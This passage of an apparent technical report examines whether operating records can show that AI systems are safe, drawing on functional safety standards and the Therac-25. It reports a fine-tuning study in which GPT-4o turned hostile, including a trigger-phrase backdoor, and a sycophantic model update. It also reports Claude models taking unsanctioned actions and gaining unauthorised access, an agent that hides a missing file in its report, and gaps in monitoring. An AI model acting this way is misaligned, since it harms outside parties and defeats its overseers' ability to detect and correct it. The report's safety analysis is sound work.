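The computers and software that run the model matter too. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made some Claude models' answers worse in August and September 2025. One fault sent requests to the wrong type of server and, in the worst hour, affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

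A usable record has to identify the whole configuration behind each answer. A plant could give each combination of weights, instructions, tools and settings its own number and log that number with every answer, as in Salako and Muhammad's driverless-car example. It would also have to store any documents and notes the model read.

Conventional impact analysis still works for some of these parts. An engineer can test the pressure database separately and confirm that its replacement returns the same values in the same units. System instructions are harder to analyze because they are part of the model's input for every answer. A line about unnecessary alarms might affect only borderline cases or might delay an important warning, and an engineer can't tell which by reading it.

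### Why retraining leaves no unchanged module

Unlike Ladkin's supplier, a developer who retrains a neural network usually has no unchanged part of the program to point to. Morikawa and Matsubara concluded in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) that engineers cannot analyse the impact of retraining in fine detail, so they have to revalidate the whole machine-learning system every time.

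A programmer who fixes a bug edits particular lines, and other engineers can trace what uses them. Training adjusts a very large number of weights by small amounts, and many of those weights also contribute to answers on unrelated subjects. Some developers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. This doesn't preserve the system's record, because the adapter changes the calculations that produce the answers.

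In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. When they then asked it selected questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, even though the code was the same. A reviewer who looked only at the code could not have told the harmless update from the harmful one. In another experiment, the model misbehaved only when the question contained a trigger phrase, so tests without the phrase would have missed the change.

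These training examples were deliberately bad, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary updates go wrong. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a case from ordinary development. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of user feedback. Each had looked beneficial individually, and OpenAI thought the combination might have caused the problem. The standard test results had also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve the release measured flattery.

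Neighbouring versions of an AI system can behave very differently. In the hacking exercises that AISI ran in 2026, an assessor who used Mythos 5's record to predict how often Mythos 5.1 would attack would have been wrong by a factor of 200.

A developer would need a long run of harmless updates to justify high confidence that the next one will do no harm. If it has released 20 updates and none made the safety function less reliable, then at 95 per cent confidence, up to 14 per cent of such updates could still be harmful. Lowering that limit to 3 per cent takes 99 harmless updates in a row, with enough evidence about each to know that it was harmless. In the driverless-car example, the old record saved nothing at 91 per cent confidence, so 20 good updates would be a weak basis for reusing it.

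### Release intervals and the time a record takes

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. According to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026), it was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, or roughly one every two weeks. A customer who always moved to the newest model would have about two weeks to build a record with each one. However, new models do not necessarily replace older ones, and a customer may be able to stay with an older model.

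The table shows how many copies would have to run to collect a failure-free record in that time, at 95 per cent confidence and the upper limit of each SIL band. The last column assumes one demand a year at each plant.

| SIL | Copies running continuously | Plants with one demand a year |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 890 | 780 |
| SIL 2 | 8,900 | 7,800 |
| SIL 3 | 89,000 | 78,000 |
| SIL 4 | 890,000 | 780,000 |

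A popular AI service might reach the numbers in the middle column. Those in the last column are far harder to reach, because a developer cannot make emergencies happen more often. The 600 vessels in the earlier example would have about 23 demands in two weeks, too few even for SIL 1. Engineers could make up the difference with simulated demands, but then the claim would rest mainly on testing.

Driverless cars have the same problem over a longer period. If Waymo changed its driving software every three months, each version would cover less than a fifth of the 275 million miles needed to show that its cars are no deadlier than the average driver. The company would have to argue that its updates do no harm, or wait until its fleet was more than five times as large.

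### Freezing a model

An owner can avoid all this by not updating. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the file, record its checksum (a short code calculated from the contents) and confirm years later that the file has not changed. The owner also has to freeze the instructions, tools, settings and serving software, and clear the memory after each task. The frozen model's identity is then easier to prove than that of many industrial products, because two copies of a file, unlike two valves, can be identical.

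Some developers that keep their weights private offer pinned versions, which customers select by a dated name. A pinned version usually fixes the weights, but the developer still controls the computers, the serving software and often some of the safeguards, and can retire the version. A plant that relies on a pinned version should get a contractual promise of notice before any change, and should regularly repeat a fixed set of test questions to detect unannounced changes.

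An owner who freezes the system gives up improvements, and a competitor's newer model may soon make fewer mistakes than the frozen one, despite its excellent record. Security is a more serious concern. If somebody finds a prompt that makes the model ignore its instructions, that prompt will work on every frozen copy until the owner changes something. The owner then has to either leave a known weakness in place or change the system and lose the record.

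Sometimes the owner can put the fix outside the model. For the pressure vessel, a filter could recognise the malicious input and close the inlet valve without using the model. If the filter can do nothing else, the owner has a good argument that the change is an unconditional improvement, and the old record keeps much of its value. A filter like this doesn't work for a system that is dangerous when it fails to act, such as one that has to keep an aircraft flying.

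Morikawa and Matsubara go further and describe an independent monitor that takes over the whole safety function. Engineers develop the monitor to the required SIL and can then treat the machine-learning component as having no safety role. The owner can update the model as long as the monitor stays unchanged and independent of it. In that design, though, the model's operating record no longer supports the safety claim.

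An owner who wants to replace a frozen model can first run the new version alongside it. The old version controls the valve while the new version's decisions go only into a log. With 600 vessels and one demand a year each, the 300 demands needed for SIL 2 would accumulate in six months, without putting anyone at risk. This works for a shutdown because each demand calls for a single decision. It works much less well for an agent that takes a hundred steps, because after the first disagreement the old version's actions determine what happens next, and the log no longer shows the situations the new version would have faced.

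A plant could reasonably leave a gauge-reading model unchanged for ten years, because the dial will still look the same at the end. An agent that reads e-mail and web pages from strangers would face newly invented attacks throughout that time, so its operating conditions would differ more and more from those in the record, even if the agent had not changed.

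## Whether all failures were detected and reported

The vessel's owner has counted the demands, compared the operating conditions and confirmed the version to help interpret the count of dangerous failures, which is zero in most proven-in-use claims. A count of zero is useful evidence only if a dangerous failure would have been detected and reported. Ladkin and Littlewood make complete detection a condition of using the zero-failure formula, but real reporting systems miss failures, sometimes nearly all of them.

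### What missing failures do to the arithmetic

If a fraction d of the dangerous failures reaches the record, then:

true failure rate = recorded failure rate / d

Ten recorded failures in 10 million hours give an apparent rate of 1 per million hours. If only a fifth of the failures were recorded, there were about 50, and the actual rate is about 5 per million hours.

A record without failures may seem immune to this, because zero divided by d is still zero. The upper limit that an assessor draws from the record is not immune, however. If each failure has a chance d of reaching the record, independently of the others, a product that fails at rate λ adds failures to the record at rate dλ. A clean record of t hours therefore limits dλ, not λ, to 3.0/t at 95 per cent confidence. The limit on the true rate is:

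λ = 3.0 / (d × t)

The 600 pressure transmitters in the earlier example had run for a combined 26.3 million hours without a recorded failure. The table shows how strong that record is as evidence.

| Share of dangerous failures recorded | Limit on the true rate, per hour | SIL band of that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| 50% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
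| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | None |

An owner can make up for a d of 10 per cent with ten times as many hours, but only if they know d. Otherwise, more hours without a report may only mean that nobody is reporting. Suppose that similar transmitters fail five times a year in a fleet of this size, that the owner sees a 10 per cent chance that the reporting system has broken down, and that a year passes without a report. If the new transmitters are no better than the others, a working system had only a 0.7 per cent chance of producing no reports, so the chance that the reporting system has broken down is now 94 per cent.

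The owner can measure d by planting failures. A maintenance manager could slip 59 faulty transmitters into the routine tests over a few years. If the technicians record all 59, then by the zero-failure formula d is at least 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This result applies only to the kinds of fault that the manager planted.

### How failures get lost

Some failures go unnoticed. A pressure transmitter frozen at a normal reading appears to work until the pressure changes. Other failures are noticed but not reported. For example, a technician may replace the frozen transmitter and throw the old one away. Some reports are also too vague to be useful. An entry such as "Replaced PT-101, OK now" omits which software version was running and whether the transmitter had stuck at a safe or dangerous reading.

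These losses compound. If people notice half of the failures, report 40 per cent of those, and describe half of the reported ones well enough for them to be classified, then d is 50% × 40% × 50%, or 10 per cent.

Some failures are also more likely to be missed than others. A transmitter that trips the shutdown by mistake stops production, so people notice, while one that stays stuck at a normal reading causes no disruption and can go unnoticed. The value of d is therefore likely to be lowest for the failures that matter most, and an average over all failures will overstate how many of these are detected and reported.

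### Therac-25

Failures of the Therac-25, the radiation therapy machine whose software faults were mentioned earlier, went undetected or unreported in all these ways. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the machine's history from lawsuits and the records of American and Canadian regulators.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) reused software from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, in the Therac-25. The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if something was wrong, but AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead. Its safety analysis of March 1983 excluded any remaining software errors, on the ground that testing on a simulator and "under field conditions" had reduced them. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong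 energy at 1 in 100 billion and gave no justification for the figure.

The Therac-20's field experience was misleading because its interlocks masked the software's faults. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began to use it. Then the trouble would stop for months. Leveson and Turner recount that the physicist Frank Borger eventually traced the problem to the students' unusual ways of editing the treatment settings, which triggered the same bug that had injured patients on the Therac-25. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so a software failure that could kill a patient looked like a minor electrical problem. Anyone who had counted injuries on the Therac-20 would have found none, and would have wrongly attributed this to the software instead of the interlocks.

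The first known overdose on the Therac-25 occurred in Marietta, Georgia, on 3 June 1985. The patient told the technician that the machine had burned her, and he or she replied that this was not possible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads of radiation, when a typical treatment dose is about 200. There was no printout of the treatment because somebody had disabled that feature. The physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an unspread electron beam, and its engineers said three days later that it could not. The patient filed a lawsuit in November 1985. AECL later maintained that nobody had reported the accident to it before March 1986, although it recalled "some rather odd questions" from the physicist.

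Seven weeks after the Georgia accident, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed and kept pressing it each time the machine stopped, until it shut down completely. The patient had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. Pressing the key was normal practice because the machine stopped so often. One therapist at another clinic reported about 40 minor dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

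AECL could not reproduce the failure but suspected a faulty switch. *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a set of teaching notes, points out that the investigation considered only hardware. AECL redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that the machine was at least five orders of magnitude safer, but admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause. In a letter to four American users, AECL asked them to check a component's position but did not mention that a patient had been hurt.

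In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip after treatment with AECL's Therac-25. Hospital staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the pattern. AECL wrote that no malfunction of the machine could have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Its physicist later explained that nobody had suspected an overdose because AECL had promised such a large improvement in safety. Trust in an unfounded reliability figure thus kept a failure out of the record, and the lack of recorded failures then seemed to confirm the figure.

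The software fault came to light in Tyler, Texas, where the machine had treated more than 500 patients in two years. On 21 March 1986 it stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had requested. The patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, and the sensors that measured the dose could not register a dose that high. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the message and, according to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, said they knew of no other overexposures. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator saw the same message while treating another patient. Both men died of their overdoses.

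Hager and the operator worked out that the fault occurred when she corrected a setting quickly, as an experienced typist would. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type. The FDA learned of the Georgia accident only after those in Texas. American rules at the time required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report injuries. A government study found that the FDA knew of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. With so few failures reported, a failure-free record at the FDA would have had to be at least 100 times as long as one with complete reporting to support the same claim.

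Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machine had run for about 50,000 failure-free hours by the day before the first accident. SIL 1 requires 300,000, so a proven-in-use claim by AECL would have failed on operating hours alone. This rough estimate assumes that the 11 machines ran for 20 machine-years in total, that each treated 20 patients a day on 250 days a year, and that half of this use came before June 1985. It also counts every treatment as an hour, which probably overstates the hours of use, since 20 patients would then have filled a 20-hour day.

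The same 50,000 treatments would have exceeded the 30,000 needed for SIL 4 if they had been counted as demands. The hourly scale is the right one for a machine in constant use, but a supplier who wanted to make a sale might have counted demands instead.

Schäbe and Braband also assume a working complaints system. According to FDA investigators, AECL had no adequate procedure for following up suspected accidents. In March 1986, after three patients had already suffered overdoses, AECL still told the hospital in Texas that there had been none.

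### When the record omits the type of failure

A log can contain every failure and still give too little detail. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad analysed a driverless-car monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none. They asked what an assessor can conclude from a log that gives only the total number of failures.

Identifying the failures is hard. When the monitor allows a movement, an analyst can look at what happened next. But a safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not prove that braking was necessary, so the analyst has to simulate the movement it prevented, including the reactions of other drivers. Salako and Muhammad assume that analysts judge both cases correctly.

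The method is conservative Bayesian inference with two unknowns. P is the probability of an unnecessary intervention on each decision, and Q is the probability of a missed danger. In the scenario, the assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that P + Q is no more than about 1 in 9 billion. The assessor also believes that neither P nor Q can be below 1 in a quadrillion, and wants to become 95 per cent confident that P + Q is below a chosen limit.

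Before the first failure, the assessor needs the same number of decisions whether or not the log distinguishes the two types. But suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, just enough to reach 95 per cent confidence in a limit, and then fails once. The number of further correct decisions needed to restore that confidence depends on whether the log distinguishes the types.

| What the assessor knows about the failure | Further correct decisions needed |
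|---|---|
| Only that it occurred | About 10 billion |
| Its type, with a minimum for both P and Q | About 10 trillion |
| Its type, with a minimum only for the sum P + Q | No number is enough |

At ten decisions a second, 10 trillion decisions would take about 280 million hours of driving. Salako and Muhammad chose the figures for illustration, not from a real safety target. The gap between the rows matters more than the figures because the assessor with the least information reaches the most optimistic conclusion, despite using a method designed to be pessimistic.

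A log that counts failures without recording their type can omit important evidence that a monitor is unsafe. Suppose a good monitor fails once in a million decisions, and 999 of every 1,000 failures are unnecessary interventions while the other is a missed danger. A bad monitor fails twice in a million decisions, and half of its failures are missed dangers. The bad monitor is only twice as likely to fail on a given decision, so a log that records only "one failure" gives weak evidence that the monitor is bad. But the bad monitor is 1,000 times as likely to miss a danger, so the assessor should be seriously worried if the log records a missed danger.

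Conservative Bayesian inference cannot account for a distinction that the assessor left out. If the log doesn't distinguish between types of failure, the safe approach is to repeat the calculation for every possible combination and keep the worst result. Two failures of unknown type could be two unnecessary interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each. Keeping the worst result can greatly reduce the confidence the assessor can claim. If the assessor has a minimum only for P + Q, the worst result is no confidence at all, however long the record.

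Salako and Muhammad leave uncertain counts and wrong labels to future work. In the Therac-25's case, those were the main problem.

### AI failures that look like successes

When a shutdown valve fails to close on demand, the pressure keeps rising and someone finds out. An AI system's failure may go unnoticed. If an operator asks an assistant to convert 60 bar into kilopascals and it answers 600 instead of 6,000, the wrong answer looks as plausible as the right one, and an operator who needed to ask is unlikely to spot the error at once. If no accident follows, the exchange is recorded as a success. If one does, investigators may never connect it with a number that someone copied from a screen a week earlier.

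An agent's report on its own work is not a reliable substitute for checking that work. Suppose a plant asks an agent to look for anomalies in twelve months of inspection records, and the file for March is missing. If the agent reports "no anomalies found" and doesn't mention the missing file, the log will show a completed task. The dose display in Texas was misleading in the same way, because the clinic relied on the malfunctioning machine to measure the dose it had delivered.

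Harm may also occur where the developer cannot see it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's hacking exercise. AISI was watching and published a report, but a software maintainer who receives malicious code from an unfamiliar account during ordinary use would have little chance of working out that an AI model wrote it, let alone which developer's model it was.

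Even failures recorded in a developer's own logs can go undetected for months. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have got online, and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. The search missed another set of transcripts with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

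Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

That is reassuring, but four incidents is a small sample. A search that catches only 47 per cent of such incidents would still have a 5 per cent chance of finding all four. The test therefore shows only that d is at least 47 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and this assumes that nobody used the known cases to design the search.

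### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One of Anthropic's arguments is that experience with its earlier models suggests that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to exist undetected in the current ones. This argument resembles a proven-in-use claim.

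Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on behalf of METR. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

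In the terms used above, their doubt was about d. If Anthropic's methods would probably miss serious misalignment, then finding none is weak evidence that it is absent. A conclusion that rests on a model's limited capabilities has to be revisited for each more capable model.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions.

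Monitoring can also lapse without anybody noticing. The blog post on the *Risk Report* mentions that Anthropic disclosed, in the report's section on chemical and biological weapons, an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter). For anything that fell into the gap, a count of zero from those months would not be evidence that no failures occurred.

### Legal duties to report incidents

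The EU AI Act deals with part of the problem that American hospitals had in 1985. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that use such a system must inform the provider if they identify a serious incident. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 or later.

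California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include deaths and injuries that result from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

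Neither law will produce the failure count that a proven-in-use claim needs. A dangerous failure in functional safety need not hurt anyone. If an assistant wrongly advises against a shutdown and the operator ignores the advice, that is a dangerous failure but would not normally be reportable under either law. Both reporting deadlines also start only when somebody finds out, so failures that nobody notices go unreported. A supplier who has never had to file a report has shown only that it knows of no reportable incidents, which is a much weaker claim than the one an assessor has to judge.

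### What complete logs can and cannot fix

AI developers can avoid many of these problems because their systems can store every input and output, along with the version, instructions and tool results. Few pressure transmitters have such a record. The clinic in Georgia had no printout of a single treatment, whereas Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for a kind of failure it had not been looking for when it stored them. Complete logs prevent most of the losses caused by vague reports and let an assessor recount old failures under a new definition. An industrial owner who learns of a new type of fault after ten years usually cannot check whether it occurred earlier.

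Logs must be kept long enough to cover failures that are discovered late. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and requires providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under that minimum, the logs of a January incident could be deleted before the incident came to light in August. Developers also have no logs from customers who run downloaded weights on their own computers. Downloaded models are the easiest to keep unchanged, so a plant that chooses one for that reason has to do its own logging.

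The bigger difficulty is that someone has to check whether a stored answer was right, by comparing it with the calibrated gauge, the correct conversion or the state of the plant afterwards. If an engineer checks 3,000 randomly chosen answers out of 30 million and finds no errors, the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. The other 29,997,000 answers add no evidence until someone checks them. The length of the record is therefore the number of answers checked, which grows only as fast as people can check them, however quickly the AI produces answers.

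Automatic checking is much faster, but the owner has to know how many errors the checker misses. If it has caught all of 300 known errors, its d is at least 99 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it then finds nothing wrong in the 30 million answers, the limit on the error rate falls to about 1 in 10 million, a result few industrial products could match. The combined confidence is at least 90 per cent, because either estimate could be wrong.

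It depends on the 300 errors resembling the ones that matter. A checker built from a similar model may have the same flaw that caused the error, and so pass the answers that most need catching. A log may also leave out the relevant facts. If an agent sends an e-mail that persuades a technician to switch off an alarm, the log will contain the e-mail but not what the technician did. An engineer can easily plant errors for an AI system by inserting thousands of wrong answers into a copy of the log and counting how many the checker finds, but somebody has to think of those errors first. For example, if AECL had tested its reporting system this way after the accident in Hamilton, it would probably have planted faulty switches.

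## How standards for AI treat operating history

The conditions on operating history come from standards written for conventional equipment. Standards bodies have since started to write separate documents for AI. The later ones refer to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes problems and methods but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical Indian edition.

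### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 sorts AI into three classes according to how well engineers know how to make it safe. Engineers can develop and review class I technology, such as a simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer sets by hand, under the existing functional safety standards. For class II, the existing standards cover only part of the problem, but engineers can identify extra methods to cover the rest. For class III, nobody yet knows a suitable set of methods.

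One product can contain components of different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III. A supplier could perhaps show from operating history that a library multiplies matrices correctly. But that history is not evidence about the model's parameters, which encode what was learned in training.

The report also grades AI by what people use it for. The examples in the table apply these usage levels to the pressure vessel.

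| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make decisions automatically | A model reads the gauge and closes the inlet valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model looks for signs that a transmitter is drifting |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A coding assistant writes the controller's trip logic |
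| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A coding assistant writes an advisory display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model runs the control valve and changes how often the pressure rises |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model schedules deliveries on a separate network |

At level D, the existing standards are enough for every class. At every other level, the model must finish learning before it goes into service, which removes one obstacle to a proven-in-use claim.

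One worked example is a warehouse robot that uses cameras and a neural network to judge distances, and stops when something is too close. It falls under usage level A1 and class II. The example lists ways to show that the network's performance can be verified, including test plans, independently reviewed results and statistical analysis, but not a service record.

### Statistics before approval, field data afterwards

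TR 5469 mentions proven in use in a discussion of complicated environments. Engineers already apply statistics to random hardware failures and to proven-in-use software, and TR 5469 describes extending this approach to AI as "relatively novel".

Engineers would calculate a confidence limit on the system's error rate from a representative test, much as in the earlier sections. The report suggests including rare events with severe consequences in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency.

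Suppose 1 in 1,000 demands at the vessel is an almost instant pressure rise, which would do 100 times as much harm as an ordinary demand if the shutdown failed. A test of 3,000 demands in their natural proportions would include only three instant rises. Passing all three would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the system fails on fewer than 63 per cent of such rises. If the test instead sampled demands in proportion to their risk, about 270 of the 3,000 would be instant rises, and passing them all would lower that limit to 1.1 per cent. A service record cannot be rebalanced this way because operators cannot choose which demands occur.

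Engineers may consider such statistics when they justify class III technology, even though the report defines class III by the absence of suitable methods. Perhaps statistics can be only part of the case for class III.

Field data are used mainly after approval. Once a system is in operation, its incident statistics provide "ongoing evidence of safety performance", and engineers use reported incidents to write new test scenarios. They also check whether the system still performs well enough to be safe, and intervene if an assumption behind the safety argument no longer holds.

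This monitoring is needed partly because of concept drift, a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the right answers. In the report's example, a model determines how close an operator may safely stand to a machine. If somebody later speeds up the machine, the model will give the same answers to the same measurements, but those answers will no longer be safe, and the model's earlier record, though still accurate, will no longer be relevant.

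The Bureau of Indian Standards edition also warns that people who have used a technology for a long time may become less alert to its risks, even though their experience can make those risks easier to identify. The benefit of maturity therefore depends on continued monitoring.

### ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO/IEC is preparing a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, under the same title as TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Technical specifications can set requirements. The three parts of the series cover requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered Parts 1 and 2 as projects in May 2024. Part 3 had reached the committee-draft stage by spring 2026, and its comment period closed on 11 April.

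According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint working group is writing the series, with experts from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508. Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice. BSI's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects.

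The published scopes of Parts 1 and 3 do not mention operating history. Part 1 is meant to be used with an applicable functional safety standard, so a developer might be able to rely on that standard's rules for proven in use. The scope leaves open the important question of whether Part 1 restricts this for trained models.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains little about AI. Morikawa and Matsubara point out that it recommends against using AI to correct faults. For the third edition, the IEC has drafted definitions of three "software technology classes" that cover AI. The 2025 draft of Part 3 covers AI only by referring to outside guidance, TR 5469 and TS 22440, so the classes presumably match those in TR 5469.

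The draft scope of Part 3 that the IEC circulated through BSI covers class I. It then lists classes II and III without a verb, so it is unclear whether the standard applies to them. The words "does not apply to" may have dropped out during editing, which would fit the decision to leave AI to other documents. If so, a class II model could not qualify under Part 3 by any route, including proven in use. If the standard does apply to class II, such a model might be able to use Route 2S.

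The text that the IEC has made public does not show whether the final edition allows proven in use for each class. Class I has the clearest prospects, because Part 3 covers it and existing software can already use Route 2S. But class I technology also needs a proven-in-use claim least, because engineers can produce ordinary design evidence for it. Such a claim would help the owner of a trained neural network much more, but there is much less reason to expect that the standard will allow it.

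The draft does give usage history a role in judging software tools. An annex on offline support tools, such as compilers, has a section on the confidence engineers can draw from a tool's past use. TR 5469 likewise includes "increased confidence from use" among the measures to consider for tools in AI development. A training tool's good record may show that it calculates correctly, but not that the training data contained enough dangerous situations.

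### ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

The car industry now uses operating history in two ways. Under ISO 26262, a manufacturer can use a component's record to justify reusing it. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), the specification for AI in road vehicles, builds on that standard and also calls for manufacturers to monitor an AI system after release and re-examine their safety argument in light of the results.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, takes a similar approach. The developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer also chooses safety performance indicators, each of which is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt.

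Suppose a safety case claims that a driverless car's camera system misses no more than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians at crossings. The fleet passes 100,000 pedestrians in a month, so the claim allows an average of 10 misses. Engineers compare the camera data with the car's other sensors and find 20. If the claim were true, the chance of finding 20 or more would be only about 0.35 per cent. The developer has to find out what was wrong with the argument and correct the car, the claim or both. The other sensors may have prevented any injuries, so the developer can discover the problem before anybody is hurt.

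### The 2020 proposal

Morikawa and Matsubara proposed five ways to bring machine-learning components into line with functional safety standards, one of which was to accept the components as proven in use. They scored each option from 0 to 3 on four kinds of cost or difficulty, where lower is better.

| Option | New development | Extra hardware | Difficulty | Work after retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
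| Independent safety monitor | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Three or more redundant components | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Assessment of the development process | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Measurement of the dangerous failure rate | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Proven in use | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Proven in use ties for the best total score in Morikawa and Matsubara's comparison, and they consider it the cheapest and easiest option. Its one bad score is for retraining, where the entry reads "relearning is not allowed". The software and the processor chip must both stay exactly the same, and they warn that this can keep developers from quickly improving a component through retraining or new chips. They call these restrictions a potentially crucial disadvantage and prefer to assess the development process and measure the failure rate.

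The paper argues briefly that proven in use should be acceptable for machine learning because many safety standards already accept the concept. Those standards accept it only under certain conditions, and the paper mainly discusses two of them, an unchanged product and the length of the operating record. It does not examine whether the new operating conditions would match the old ones or whether anybody would notice failures. It gives a year or more as an example of long-term use, but a year's record from a single component is far too short even for SIL 1.

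Measuring the failure rate, one of the options they prefer, has its own weakness. They borrow a formula from a specification for safety sensors. If L is the highest permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of demands per hour, the share of outputs within a safe range must satisfy:

P > 1 − L/D

For SIL 3, the specification allows at most 1 in 40 million outputs to fall outside the safe range. Confirming this directly at 95 per cent confidence would take 120 million outputs without an unsafe one. In one example, a model measures distances and its errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Engineers could then estimate the spread from a modest sample and calculate how rare extreme errors should be. At 1 in 40 million, this means extrapolating to more than five standard deviations from the average. But a neural network that usually misjudges a distance by a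 few centimetres may occasionally fail to see the object at all, and engineers could learn almost nothing about that risk from the bell curve.

### Operating data in AI safety cases

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted the evidence in AI safety cases into seven families. Operational and field data are one family, alongside empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, model-based and formal-methods evidence. A developer can combine them as each claim requires.

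Under the 2020 proposal, the model stays unchanged so that its operating record remains valid. Lee and colleagues expect the model to change, sometimes without the owner's involvement, because many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and updates. Such changes can invalidate existing evidence, so developers have to track which evidence applies to which version and produce new evidence as the system changes. Developers then have reason to revise the safety case after an update, whereas in a proven-in-use claim an update can invalidate the operating record.

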